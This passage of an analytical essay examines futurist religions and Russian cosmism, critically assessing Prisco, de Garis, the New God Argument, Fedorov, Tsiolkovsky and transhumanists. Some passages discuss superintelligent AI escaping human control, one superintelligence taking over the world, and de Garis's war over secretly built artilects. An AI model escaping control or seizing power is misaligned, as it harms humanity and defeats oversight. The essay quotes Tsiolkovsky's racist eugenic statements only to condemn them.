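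In the same interview he said that nobody would be able to control superintelligent AI in the long term, any more than parents can control children who are slightly quicker than they are. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Whether a democracy or a terrorist group gets a powerful AI first matters much less if neither can control it, and a halt that everyone observed would then look more attractive. Prisco could reply that the first systems will be controllable and that only their successors will escape, but winning the race would then bring only a temporary advantage before everyone ended up with a machine that nobody controls.

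This did not trouble him, because he expected the machines to be friendly. He agreed with the scientist James Lovelock that digital life will replace humans as the leading form of intelligence, but he thought it would take humans along, partly because future AIs may contain parts copied from human minds. He gave no evidence that a machine with human parts would care about the remaining humans, and people, whose minds are entirely human, have often treated each other badly.

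Prisco also gave a cosmic reason to hurry. Some physicists suspect that pockets of order, such as living things, help the universe as a whole become disordered faster. Accelerationists conclude that people carry out the universe's will by building highly ordered systems, including AI. But the fact that an act increases disorder doesn't make it a duty, since starting a forest fire would increase disorder too. Prisco softened the idea by pointing out that humans are part of the universe, so their wishes are part of its will. That reasoning also applies to the wishes of people who want to pause AI.

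### The Order of Cosmic Engineers

The group for which Prisco drafted his principles started in 2008. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*, he announced it at a conference in the virtual world Second Life. Its first large meeting took place that June in a city in the online game *World of Warcraft*, with every participant attending as a game character. Martine Rothblatt, the biopharmaceutical executive who created Terasem, hosted the second meeting in July.

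In *Awaken the Universe*, co-founder Philippe Van Nedervelde (2008) presented the order's prospectus, which gave its mission as filling the universe with "benign intelligence". Members would first build a worldwide community and then virtual worlds fit to live in permanently. Later they would learn to upload minds, join those minds into a larger society, and turn matter throughout the cosmos into a medium for computation. Finally, they would create and contemplate new universes with physical laws of their own design.

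The founders called the order an "unreligion". Van Nedervelde said it would copy the wholesome social activities and ethical insights of religions but leave out their bad features. The prospectus also rejected belief on faith, since members wanted to find things out and build them. Prisco was willing to accept the word "religious" if it meant looking for truth, meaning and transcendence, and he added that he wanted to build transcendence if he didn't find it.

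The word "responsible" appears several times in the order's list of aims, but none of the aims is to prevent a disaster. The founders also did not explain how they would separate the good features of religion from the bad. For example, loyalty helps a congregation look after its sick, but it also makes its members slow to report a corrupt leader.

The order's best-known public act was its January 2009 statement, "YES! to Transhumanism". IEET's *Cosmic Engineers Defend Transhumanism's Radicalism* (2009) described it as a call to defend the movement's wilder ideas against people who wanted to play them down. The philosopher Russell Blackford responded in *On the Yes! statement by the Order of Cosmic Engineers* that until that day he could not have said what the group was, although several of its leaders were his allies or friends. Few outsiders can have known more about the order than this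 fellow transhumanist did. Prisco's Turing Church had effectively replaced the order within about two years of the order's launch.

### The Artilect War

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains, thought that a religion of this kind would help to cause a catastrophe. In *The Artilect War*, an early version of his 2005 book, de Garis (2001) predicted that the great political question of the century would be whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. He called supporters Cosmists and opponents Terrans. Goertzel thought this use of "Cosmist" broadly matched his own, though he hoped that the war would never happen.

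The word "godlike" rests on a calculation. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a later paper with the same title, multiplied the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 signals a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations per second

De Garis then estimated that a hand-held computer storing one bit on each atom could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second, a trillion trillion times his figure for the human brain, and that one the size of an asteroid could perform 10⁵². He expected one-bit-per-atom storage by about 2020, but commercial memory was still far from it by then. He accepted that operations per second measure speed, not intelligence, and assumed that neuroscientists would eventually discover how to turn speed into intelligence.

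For Cosmists, building artilects would be "a scientist's religion". De Garis shared this faith and wrote about it with feeling. He said that traditional religions insulted his intelligence, but that he still felt drawn to religion and that a god people could actually build would satisfy this desire. He compared the energy this faith might release to the energy Islam gave the Arabs in the seventh century. He also expected it to produce fanaticism, as major religions have, and wrote that it would "help create the artilect war".

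In de Garis's scenario, household robots become smarter each year until the public grows frightened. After some serious accidents, the United Nations bans further progress and governments begin to spy on researchers. The most committed Cosmists flee to an asteroid, perhaps disguised as a mining company or a religious order, and secretly build artilects and weapons there. The Terrans feel they must strike before the artilects are ready, and the Cosmists prepare for the attack. De Garis offered this as speculation, and in the later paper he had the Terrans seize a world government and begin a purge instead, but he thought billions would die in either case.

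De Garis believed that companies and armies would develop AI regardless of religion, so at first nobody needs faith to build it. Once a ban removes the profits, the people who continue are those who think they are building a god. A cosmic religion might therefore do little harm while AI is legal but a great deal once governments try to stop it.

#### Billions of deaths and a show of hands

De Garis projected his death toll by extending a graph of deaths in past wars to the late twenty-first century. He put the dead at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If the toll was 1 million in about 1810 and 75 million in 1945, it doubled about every 22 years, and at that rate it would reach about 7.7 billion by 2090, nearly as many people as are alive today. Historians usually put the Napoleonic dead at several million, and starting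 from 5 million lowers the result to about 1.4 billion.

A forecast that changes so much when one old number changes is unreliable. De Garis also chose only the largest wars, and three points can't show that a trend will last another century. At most, the graph suggests how deadly a world war might be, but it gives no reason to think people will fight one over AI.

He also asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. He took the even split as a sign that the conflict would be bitter.

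De Garis reported no dates, places or numbers of voters. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are probably keener on them than the general public, and these people had just heard a speaker who found the prospect magnificent. Raising a hand also commits no one to act, and de Garis noticed that most of his listeners, like him, felt torn. The votes show that some audiences will accept a risk of extinction in the abstract, but they are weak evidence of how many people would fight to build the machines. De Garis expected most of the public to side with the Terrans in the end.

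De Garis called himself a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. He kept building artificial brains because he thought dangerous machines were decades away and useful ones would come first, and he wrote the book so that humanity could stop people like him if it wanted to. He saw no way to prevent the war. Some people hoped everyone could merge with the machines, but he thought this would work only if all of humanity did so at the same pace. If a mother put a tiny artilect into her baby's brain, nearly all of the child's thinking would be alien to her, and Terrans would say she had killed her baby. Goertzel's slow transformation over several centuries would have much the same result, but Goertzel considered it growth.

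### The New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon and Joseph West, two Mormon transhumanists, took a more hopeful line. Their New God Argument is meant to show that people who trust in humanity's superhuman future should also believe in something like God. Cannon has revised the wording over the years, but the core of it runs as follows:

1. Humanity will not go extinct before it becomes superhuman.
2. Either humanity will probably go extinct first, or superhumans would probably not have more decentralised destructive power than humans have, or superhumans would probably be more compassionate than humans are.
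3. Superhumans probably would have more decentralised destructive power.
4. So superhumans would probably be more compassionate than humans are.
5. Either humanity will probably go extinct first, or superhumans would probably not create many worlds like those in their past, or superhumans probably created our world.
6. Superhumans probably would create many such worlds.
7. So superhumans probably created our world.

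A compassionate creator counts as God in some religions, including Mormonism, which teaches that God was once like us and that humans can become gods. The logic is sound in outline, since the second and fifth premises each offer three possibilities and the other premises rule out two in each case, leaving the third.

Cannon and West call the first premise an assumption of faith, so anyone may decline it. They can reply that the argument is for people who already trust in a superhuman future, and that those who reject the premise should admit that they expect humanity to die out first. A Terran would readily admit this, because she wants humans to stay human for as long as possible and no species lasts forever. Her ideal future therefore ends in extinction, which is failure by the argument's standard.

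The argument also cannot reassure anyone about AI. Its premise is that humanity survives, so using it to show that humanity will survive would be circular.

#### From destructive power to compassion

The second premise depends on the idea that if any angry individual had a weapon that could destroy a city, a society would not last long unless its members had very little wish to use one. A civilisation that has survived with such weapons in many hands must therefore be unusually kind. Cannon's wider view of ethics supports this. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (2010), he suggested that some moral principles rest on how power persists and spreads, and may be as unchanging as the laws of physics.

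But a society can survive dangerous weapons without compassion. Its members might live under constant surveillance, fear retaliation, have excellent defences, or live so far apart that no weapon reaches everyone. If one government or machine held all the power, the third premise would be false, because power would no longer be decentralised. Many AI researchers worry about a single superintelligence taking over the world, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to be kind.

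Even if superhumans felt real compassion, they might not extend it to humans. De Garis pointed out that people swat mosquitoes without a thought, although a mosquito is a marvel of engineering. Superhumans could be just as careless with humans, who can't retaliate, while treating their equals gently because they can.

There is also a selection effect. Bomb-disposal experts who live to retire probably have steady hands, but a new recruit may not. Similarly, surviving civilisations may be compassionate because the others destroyed themselves, and humanity does not yet know which kind it is.

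#### From created worlds to a creator

The fifth premise generalises Bostrom's simulation argument that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, we are probably living in one. Cannon and West allow any method of creation, including making new physical universes. If superhumans made 99 worlds like their own past for every original one, and nobody inside could tell the difference, the chance of living in an original would be 1 in 100.

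The sixth premise is easier to deny, because nobody knows what superhumans would want to do. It is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that they are compassionate, because a compassionate being able to create worlds might refuse to create one that contains plague and genocide.

Cannon's theology allows a reply. Joseph Smith taught that God, finding himself among lesser intelligences, organised matter to help them become like him. Mormon tradition also holds that God works within eternal laws he cannot change, so on this view he cannot skip the painful parts of raising others up. The reply is consistent, but it depends on a claim about God's limits that nobody can check.

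### Build, slow down or wait

The practical test of these doctrines is what a sincere follower would do about superintelligence.

| Doctrine | What should a follower do? | When should a follower stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's cosmism | Build it, and design in good values | At no stated point; look for a safer path |
| Order of Cosmic Engineers | Build it responsibly | At no stated point |
| Cosmism in *The Artilect War* | Build it, in secret if necessary | Never |
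| New God Argument | Trust in a superhuman future and work for it | At no stated point |

None of the four tells followers to slow down now or gives a level of danger at which they should stop. De Garis came closest when he spoke for himself. He wanted humanity to make an informed decision once artificial brains threatened to become much smarter than people, and to start the debate long before that.

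None of them recommends waiting either, though some followers might draw that lesson. A person who reads that humanity "will" spread to the stars, or who trusts that it will not go extinct, may feel that the risk is under control. Cannon saw this danger and wrote that complacency would never be justified. He reminded readers of the biblical story of Nineveh, whose people heard a prophecy of destruction and escaped it by changing their behaviour. He also worried about believers who think that the terrible prophecies must come true before the good ones can. His faith therefore includes a call to prevent catastrophes, but he draws that call from his reading of scripture, and someone could accept every premise of the New God Argument without it.

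In these writings, only de Garis's Terrans want to stop superintelligence, and he portrays them as killers. In his early version, however, they secure a ban through public pressure and the United Nations, and war follows because some Cosmists refuse to obey it.

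## Russian cosmism in its texts and its historical influence

Goertzel took the name of his philosophy from Russian cosmism. That name was applied later to Russian thinkers, from Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) on, who saw mastering nature, death and space as humanity's task. Fedorov worked as a librarian in Moscow, gave his salary to the poor and kept his philosophy in manuscript. According to Siddiqi's *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (2016), two disciples published the first volume of *The Philosophy of the Common Task* three years after he died, printing 480 copies and giving them to interested intellectuals.

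### The Common Task

Fedorov considered death a defect in nature that people had a duty to correct. He reasoned that everyone receives life from parents, who then die, and that children who give nothing back are living at their parents' expense. Children must therefore bring their parents back to life. Their parents had the same duty to their own parents, so the duty extends to everyone who has ever lived. He called this work the Common Task because every human being had a share in it.

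Fedorov expected scientists to find the scattered particles of dead bodies and put them back together. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks* points out that he never described the machinery for doing this. The philosopher Mikhail Epstein, in Filosofia's *Cosmism* (2021), explains that Fedorov wanted museums, which already preserve traces of the dead, to become laboratories of resurrection. Fedorov wanted to resurrect everyone, whereas Bainbridge later offered rebirth only to people who earned it. He believed humanity's work would be unfinished as long as anyone was still dead.

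Since resurrection was a long way off, Fedorov also proposed work that could start at once. A drought in 1891 brought famine to much of Russia, and *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) treats the Common Task partly as an answer to such disasters. Fedorov had heard that Americans were trying to bring down rain with explosives. Armies had explosives, discipline and a steady supply of conscripts, so he proposed that they fight droughts instead of one another. Explosives turned out to be useless for making rain, but the proposal avoids a problem that troubled Bainbridge, who could not see who would pay for his great project. States already pay for armies, so Fedorov only had to persuade them to use those armies differently.

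The new enemy was nature. Fedorov imagined huge towers in the Pamir Mountains that would control the weather, and he thought people would eventually steer the Earth through space like a ship. They would also have to settle other worlds, partly to recover scattered particles and partly to make room. Fedorov wrote that "without possession of heavenly space the co-existence of all generations is impossible". The Latecomer cites an estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, roughly fourteen times the number alive today.

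#### Extinction as permanent death

Nineteenth-century physicists predicted that the universe would run out of usable energy, leaving the Earth frozen and lifeless. The narrator of Dostoevsky's novel *The Adolescent* asks why he should love a future humanity that will end as dust on an icy rock. The Nation's *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia* presents Fedorov's philosophy as an answer to this fear. For Fedorov, extinction would have been worse still, because every death in history would become permanent with nobody left to raise the dead.

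People could fear extinction in this way only after they gave up some older beliefs. *Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) dates this change to the Enlightenment. Earlier thinkers had assumed that the cosmos was moral and that whatever could exist would exist, so no species could vanish for good. Geologists then found evidence of past catastrophes, scholars of population began to describe humans as one vulnerable species among others, and mathematicians developed ways to estimate distant dangers. Fedorov accepted that nature would not protect humanity, but he kept the Christian hope that the dead would rise.

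Some Russian researchers now claim Fedorov as a forerunner. Kononov, in an article on the Common Task and "the problem of salvation of human race", calls the philosophy a milestone for a new science of civilisation's security. This is generous, because although Fedorov wanted humanity to survive and proposed ways to control natural disasters, he did not estimate how likely any disaster was, and he saw technology mainly as a means of rescue.

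### What Fedorov changed in Christianity

Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian, and his main hopes came from the church. Easter, which celebrates Christ's resurrection, is the greatest Orthodox feast. Orthodox Christians also hope for theosis, a transformation in which people, and eventually the whole creation, come to share in God's life. Fedorov made fulfilling these hopes a task for human beings.

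Fedorov turned from *voskresenie*, the resurrection that believers wait for, to *voskreshenie*, the act of raising somebody else. The two Russian words differ by one letter, and Medzibrodszky, in a thesis on Fedorov, translates them as passive and active resurrection. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov took his model from the story of Lazarus, whom Jesus called out of the tomb. Nobody can imitate Christ's own resurrection, but Fedorov thought people could learn to do for their ancestors what Christ had done for Lazarus.

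Fedorov also read the prophecy of the Last Judgement as a warning, and believed humanity could avert the judgement by completing the Common Task. Like Cannon after him, he took the story of Nineveh as his model. In Wessinger's terms, this is avertive millennialism.

This gives God only a small role, and the literary scholar Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014), who edited the first Soviet collection of Fedorov's writings, accepted that. Filosofia's *Semenova, Svetlana* quotes her view that if God exists, people are the "active tools" of his will, and if he doesn't, they can create a divine existence for themselves. Believers and atheists could therefore work on the same project, which appeals to anyone designing a science-based religion. But they might react differently if their experiments failed, because believers could still trust God to raise the dead, while atheists could only keep experimenting.

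The project is also compulsory, even for people who would rather stay dead. Siddiqi suggests that one can read it as "distinctly totalitarian" because everybody has to take part.

### Tsiolkovsky and the happy atoms

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a schoolteacher whom Bainbridge counted among the founders of spaceflight, thought people would need a way off the Earth. He feared overpopulation, geological disasters, dangers from space and the death of the Sun. He wanted people to settle space, live on solar energy and evolve into a species that could survive without a planet.

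In 1903 he published mathematical work showing that rockets could make this possible. His rocket equation gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 8 kilometres per second. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, then by Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation the rocket must start about 7.4 times as heavy as it finishes, so fuel makes up about 86% of its starting mass. Gravity and air resistance raise the fuel share further. An engineer can use the equation without knowing what Tsiolkovsky believed.

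Tsiolkovsky believed that every atom is alive. In his view, an atom in a rock has no memory or sense of time, so it notices nothing until it becomes part of a living body again. The atom therefore experiences its lives as one uninterrupted life, and death is an illusion. Siddiqi thinks this belief largely explains why Tsiolkovsky showed surprisingly little sorrow when several of his children died young, two of them by suicide. The belief also weakens the case for saving humanity, because atoms that lost their human bodies could live happily in other creatures.

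Tsiolkovsky's ethics started from the same idea. If a person's atoms will one day belong to other creatures, that person has a selfish reason to want those creatures to live well. Tsiolkovsky concluded that people should eliminate imperfect life. He called for a "battle against the procreation of defective people and animals", and in 1918 he wrote that the benefit of any atom "requires the extinction also of the lowest races of humanity". The same reasoning could also support relieving suffering wherever it occurs. His premises about atoms don't determine which lives are imperfect, so he relied on the racism and eugenics of his time to decide.

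Tsiolkovsky's programme is a serious warning for any movement devoted to survival, because it might have protected humanity from a dying Sun while killing a large part of it. Fedorov's followers would have had a principled reason to object, since they wanted to resurrect every person, but a movement that cares only about the survival of the species would not.

In *The Philosophy of Russian Cosmism as a Theoretical Basis of the Modern Transhumanist Movement*, a Russian-language comparison of the two movements, Krasnikov (2022) notes that the other cosmists never condemned Tsiolkovsky's eugenic ideas, whereas today's transhumanist organisations firmly reject eugenics. He suggests this is because most cosmists wrote before the Nazis came to power and because cosmism had no organisation that could disown anyone.

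### Vernadsky and the thinking planet

Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a founder of geochemistry, studied how living things alter the Earth's rocks, water and air, and concluded that human thought had become a geological force. He used the term "noosphere" for the part of the planet reshaped by thought, a concept he developed alongside the French thinkers Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Unlike some other cosmists, he did not plan to resurrect the dead.

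Vernadsky came closer than the others to today's worries about technology. In 1922, he warned that people would soon control atomic energy, and asked whether they would use it for good or to destroy themselves. He believed scientists had to take responsibility for the results of their discoveries. He also hoped that people would learn to make food directly from sunlight and minerals, as plants do, and so stop depending on other living things.

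By the late 1930s he was more confident, arguing that civilisation could not be destroyed, because it had grown out of the planet's long geological development. But a long geological history does not guarantee survival, since most species in the fossil record are extinct. His argument could persuade scientists that they did not need to be careful, even though his earlier warning had given them a reason to be.

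### Religion without God before and after the revolution

A group within Lenin's own party, known as the God-builders, tried to design a new religion. In *Religion and Socialism*, published in two volumes from 1908, the Bolshevik critic Anatoly Lunacharsky argued that Marxism needed the emotional power of religion and proposed that socialists worship the humanity of the future. Believers would no longer expect to go to heaven, but they would overcome their fear of death by feeling part of a collective that outlived them. The novelist Maxim Gorky dramatised the idea in *A Confession* (1908), in which the combined will of a crowd enables a paralysed girl to walk.

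The God-builders were mainly concerned with despair and said little about extinction. They are relevant here because they tried to supply motivation that a secular doctrine lacked. In 1909 they ran a school for a small group of Russian workers on the island of Capri, and the Bolshevik leadership condemned their teaching that same year. Lenin told Gorky in 1913 that building a god was no better than looking for one. The movement never acquired a congregation. Its founders had hoped to inspire an existing party, whose leader thought that any religion would make workers easier to rule.

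The Anarchist-Biocosmists, an artists' collective that formed around 1920, treated death and confinement to the Earth as forms of oppression and demanded immortality and freedom to travel in space as basic rights. When Lenin died in 1924, they announced a programme to resurrect him. According to Siddiqi, they published two short-lived journals, filled mostly with poems against death, and soon disappeared.

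Epstein connects the government's treatment of Lenin's body with Fedorov. He writes that the architects designed the mausoleum in Moscow to keep the body until future technology could revive it. This claim has some support, since Leonid Krasin, an engineer who helped plan the preservation, had said in 1921 that science would one day bring great historical figures back to life. But that does not show that the government shared Krasin's hope, and the party had obvious political reasons to display the leader it had just lost.

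Gorky continued to admire Fedorov, though he doubted that immortality was possible. In 1928 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that he had repeated one of Fedorov's sayings to Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state. The saying compared freedom without control over nature to freeing peasants without giving them land.

### Did cosmism drive the Soviet space programme?

Popular accounts often trace Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight to Fedorov. The documentary-maker George Carey wrote that Fedorov had "set Russians on course" for it. Epstein makes the milder claim that Fedorov's imagination "implicitly" motivated Soviet spaceflight, and he describes Fedorov as Tsiolkovsky's teacher.

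Siddiqi checked this story against archives and memoirs and found very little to support it. Tsiolkovsky did study as a teenager in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked. His published autobiography says that he met Fedorov there, but in the handwritten original he wrote only that he had noticed him. Siddiqi found no other mention of Fedorov in Tsiolkovsky's writings. Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne with first making him think about rockets. He began publishing his cosmic philosophy in 1914, eleven years after his first major paper on spaceflight.

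The people who built the rockets do not seem to have taken their inspiration from that philosophy either. Tsiolkovsky published 68 philosophical works, mostly at his own expense, but Siddiqi found no published comment on them in the Soviet media of the 1920s and 1930s. Sergei Korolev, who led the work on Sputnik, and Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines for Gagarin's flight, praised Tsiolkovsky as a pioneer and read Yakov Perelman's popular science books, but they left no sign that they knew about Tsiolkovsky's idea that atoms can be happy.

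According to Siddiqi, hundreds of memoirs of the Soviet space programme appeared in the 1990s, when their writers could criticise the state freely, and none hints at a religious motive. This makes it less likely that engineers had such motives and hid them because the country was officially atheist. Some engineers may still have absorbed cosmist ideas without knowing where they came from, but that possibility cannot support the claim that cosmism drove the programme.

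Siddiqi's evidence also supports Bainbridge's description of the early rocket enthusiasts as secular. It suggests that the Soviet space programme grew out of popular science, national ambition and military rivalry rather than Fedorov's ideas. A programme inspired by Fedorov would have been the best historical precedent for a cosmic religion that changes what states do.

### A tradition that got its name in 1970

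Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky called himself a cosmist. The phrase "Russian cosmism" probably first appeared in print in 1970, in an encyclopedia article about Vernadsky. Semenova's edition of Fedorov followed in 1982, and during the 1990s the literature grew into a movement. The German historian Michael Hagemeister has argued that late Soviet writers constructed the tradition from thinkers who had not seen themselves as a group. He also traced many of Tsiolkovsky's ideas about living matter to the Germans Gustav Fechner and Ernst Haeckel, so those ideas were not especially Russian.

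*State Ideology, Science, and Pseudoscience in Russia* describes cosmism as a movement that survived underground after the Soviet state suppressed it in the 1920s. The secret police did kill some of Fedorov's followers, including Nikolai Setnitsky, whom they shot in 1937. But Siddiqi found that Fedorov's ideas barely circulated in the 1920s, even though the authorities still tolerated a good deal of mystical writing. This suggests that there was no large cosmist movement for the state to suppress.

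Defenders of the tradition reply that its members shared an idea even if they lacked a name for it. Semenova called the idea active evolution, meaning that humans are unfinished and should consciously direct their own development and that of the world. A sympathetic essay in e-flux, an art journal, describes a "family of ideas" with a scientific branch and a religious one. Young (2012), in *The Russian Cosmists*, also divides the cosmists into religious and scientific thinkers, and describes their shared background in Russian religion, philosophy and esoteric thought. Young finds their ideas inspiring but would not urge his friends to live by them, and he warns that some people would call them "kooky".

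The name "Russian cosmism" came late, but that doesn't by itself invalidate the category, since the builders of Gothic cathedrals didn't call them Gothic either. Fedorov also had disciples, from the two men who published his work to a handful of poets, philosophers and artists in the 1920s. The category becomes misleading when people treat a resemblance as proof of influence. Vernadsky, for example, had probably never heard of Fedorov. Young and the e-flux essay both count the theologian Sergei Bulgakov as a religious cosmist, but *In the absence of god's plan* recounts that he criticised visions of an endless human future because they had no place for an end of history.

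### The link to Western transhumanism

The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov* calls cosmism "a direct precursor to modern transhumanism". Krasnikov compared the core concepts of the two movements to look for continuity. Both want to direct human evolution and to defeat death, or at least delay it for a very long time. But he found no mention of cosmism as a predecessor in the best-known transhumanist texts, whose authors usually trace their ideas to the Enlightenment. This counts against the claim if "direct" means that the first transhumanists got their ideas from the Russians.

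He also said that cosmists imagined a finished ideal world, while transhumanists expect endless improvement. Semenova would have disagreed, since she thought that Fedorov's Kingdom of God would keep changing and that an unchanging paradise would be much like death.

Few Western readers could have known Fedorov's work before transhumanism began. e-flux's *No Man's Space* says that his ideas reached the West slowly, often through references in books by the émigré philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, and that the first book-length surveys appeared in the late 1970s. An English selection of his writings, *What Was Man Created For?*, came out in 1990, the same year that the philosopher Max More published the essay that gave the word transhumanism its present meaning.

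Some writers guess at cosmism's influence. In *Lenin Walked on the Moon*, the French author Michel Eltchaninoff wonders whether Elon Musk met any cosmists when he visited Russia. *The pseudo-metaphysics of Russian Cosmism*, a Georgetown CERES review, calls this wild conjecture.

The best-documented link between Russian cosmism and Western transhumanism is through Vernadsky, who shared the concept of the noosphere with Teilhard. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", introduced Teilhard's best-known book to English readers. This link does not extend back to Fedorov, whose influence on Western futurists becomes clear only later, when people such as Goertzel and Prisco read about the Russian cosmists and claimed them as predecessors. Earlier Western ideas are better described as resembling Fedorov's than as derived from them. People who admire science and hate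 death can arrive at similar plans independently, especially if they grew up among Christians who expected the dead to rise.

### Cosmism in Russia today

Russians have used cosmism to support very different attitudes to technology. In the 1970s and 1980s, some combined it with concern for the environment, although Fedorov had called nature an enemy. In 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, a senior security official and former head of the KGB's analytical department, proposed it as a basis for Russia's national identity.

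The Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012, took up that proposal. In The Conversation, Juliette Faure (2021) described it as a group of about 50 academics, journalists, politicians, clerics and former soldiers with an anti-Western and imperialist programme. The presidential administration partly funded it. In November 2020 the club devoted an issue of its journal to the opposition between cosmism and transhumanism. The contributors rejected transhumanism as a Western attempt to free individuals from human nature by joining them to machines. They presented cosmism as a Russian effort to make humanity more spiritual, based on a literal reading of the Bible's promises of resurrection.

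The club wants advanced technology, but under the control of an authoritarian state and in the service of what it calls Russian civilisation. Its members call this "technocratic traditionalism". Its president, Aleksandr Prokhanov, also speaks of "Cosmism-Leninism", which lets him claim both the tsars' Orthodox faith and Soviet industry as part of one heritage.

Faure found signs that these ideas had reached powerful people. Prokhanov presented a film about his national vision at the Russian parliament in 2019. That year Valery Zorkin, the president of the Constitutional Court, quoted an advocate of cosmism in a speech and spoke of "universal salvation". These examples show that officials found the language useful, but not that it changed any policy, since Russia had other reasons to compete in space and weapons.

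The club has kept Fedorov's belief that Russia has a special mission, but it has dropped his proposal that soldiers stop fighting one another and use their weapons against drought. In 2014 the Russian air force named a missile-carrying bomber after the club. A doctrine that encourages a technological race between great powers would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, whatever its followers believe about resurrection.

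Other Russians welcomed the union of people and machines. Dmitry Itskov, a media entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to make people immortal by moving them into artificial bodies. His timetable had four stages:

1. By 2020, a person would control a humanoid robot by thought.
2. By 2025, surgeons would move the brain of a dying person into an artificial body.
3. By 2035, engineers would transfer a personality into an artificial brain.
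4. By 2045, people would have bodies made of something like a hologram.

The second deadline passed without such an operation. Itskov's plan also differs from Fedorov's in that it would save people who are alive when the technology arrives, but not those who died earlier.

For *The Future of Immortality* (2019), the anthropologist Anya Bernstein did fieldwork in Russia among people who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, transhumanists who expect to live in new bodies, and religious readers of Fedorov. All three groups draw on Fedorov's ideas and agree that death is an evil that humans should abolish, but they disagree about what has to survive, whether God has any part in it, and what Fedorov asked of them. By Fedorov's own standard, a generation that made itself immortal without resurrecting its parents would have failed. Fieldwork of this kind cannot establish how many Russians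 hold such views.

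## Transhumanists on whether to replace religion

Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", wanted people to keep religion without believing that God revealed it. In *Religion without Revelation* (1927), he traced religion to the feeling that some things are sacred. He thought this feeling could survive without belief in a god and could attach to a picture of the world that scientists accept.

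Thirty years later, Huxley (1957) set out such a picture in *Transhumanism*. He argued that evolution had produced a species that understood it, so humans now decided its direction on Earth. He compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of "the biggest business of all" and unable to refuse the job, which was to develop human potential as fully as possible. Huxley called this a "new belief" and gave it a one-sentence creed, "I believe in transhumanism".

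Huxley often made predictions about technology, but he left them out of this essay and concentrated on the inner life, as Farman (2022) points out in an encyclopedia entry with the same title. If people can learn the technique of dancing or tennis, Huxley asked, why shouldn't they learn the technique of mystical ecstasy or spiritual peace? He wanted researchers to study such techniques and teach them to everyone.

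Huxley did not explain who would teach the new belief or what believers would do together. Nor did he discuss extinction, though he worried about population growth and wanted policy to favour the "quality of people" over their number. Farman describes him as a eugenicist, so his belief was open to the same abuse as Tsiolkovsky's. He later became the first president of the British Humanist Association, whose celebrants conduct weddings and funerals without God, which is useful work but far from directing evolution.

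### The Extropians

Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, was much more hostile to religion. In the late 1980s he and a colleague, Tom Morrow, started a journal called *Extropy* and later founded an institute with the same name. They chose the word to mean the opposite of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder.

In his 1990 essay on transhumanism, More argued that religion survives largely because it gives people meaning and purpose. He ended by calling for no more gods and no more faith, and he wanted a philosophy to supply the meaning instead. His later essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats his 1990 definition of transhumanism as a class of "philosophies of life".

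*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) based values on human well-being instead of "an external religious authority". More's seven principles included perpetual progress, rational thinking and "practical optimism", which he offered as an alternative to both blind faith and pessimism. The document was version 3.0 and had already changed several times. Readers could disagree with a principle and wait for a revision, which believers in a revealed scripture could hardly do.

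The Extropians had some of the social life of a religion. They held conferences and parties, and several members took new names, including More, who was born Max O'Connor. They also had a handshake, described by the journalist Ed Regis in *Wired* in 1994, in which two people locked fingers and threw their hands up towards the sky. Farman writes that many of today's futurists trace their first excitement about transhumanism to these gatherings. In 2006, the institute's board closed it and declared its mission essentially complete. The Extropians had spread their ideas, but they had not tried to build a community that would look after its members for life.

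More's view of religion seems to have softened. Carmichael reports in *Why There's Still Room for Spirituality in Transhumanism* that More thinks transhumanists can keep all of religion's benefits without the supernatural. Goertzel hoped for much the same from his post-religion.

### Kurzweil's conversation about a new religion

In a conversation with Bill Gates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil said "We need a new religion" (quoted in Cannon, 2014, *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*). He argued that a main role of the old religions had been to rationalise death at a time when nobody could do much about it. The new religion would keep respect for human consciousness from traditional religion, and the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences.

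Gates suggested the religion would need a charismatic leader. Kurzweil replied that such leaders belonged to the old model, and the two men joked about a charismatic operating system instead. When Gates asked whether it would have a God, Kurzweil said "Not yet". He expected intelligence to spread through the matter and energy of the universe until the universe woke up, and that was as close to God as he could imagine.

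The conversation is playful, and Kurzweil did not follow it with a plan for a church. His reasoning also leaves the new religion with little purpose, because if medicine is about to defeat death, people need doctors more than a new way to rationalise dying. The same book has a long chapter on the dangers of new technology, but Kurzweil did not suggest that the religion would help address them.

Cannon thinks religious language made Kurzweil famous. He points out that Kurzweil was already a successful inventor but became widely known as a thinker only after books such as *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Those books also made bold forecasts with specific dates, and they came out as computers and the internet were changing ordinary life. Either the forecasts or the timing could explain the books' success.

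### What transhumanists believe

Anyone founding a religion of the human future would probably look for the first recruits in transhumanist organisations, most of whose members were not religious. Farman put the share of atheists and agnostics at 72% to 85%, but the surveys behind that range are hard to check because Cimino gave no dates or sample sizes for them.

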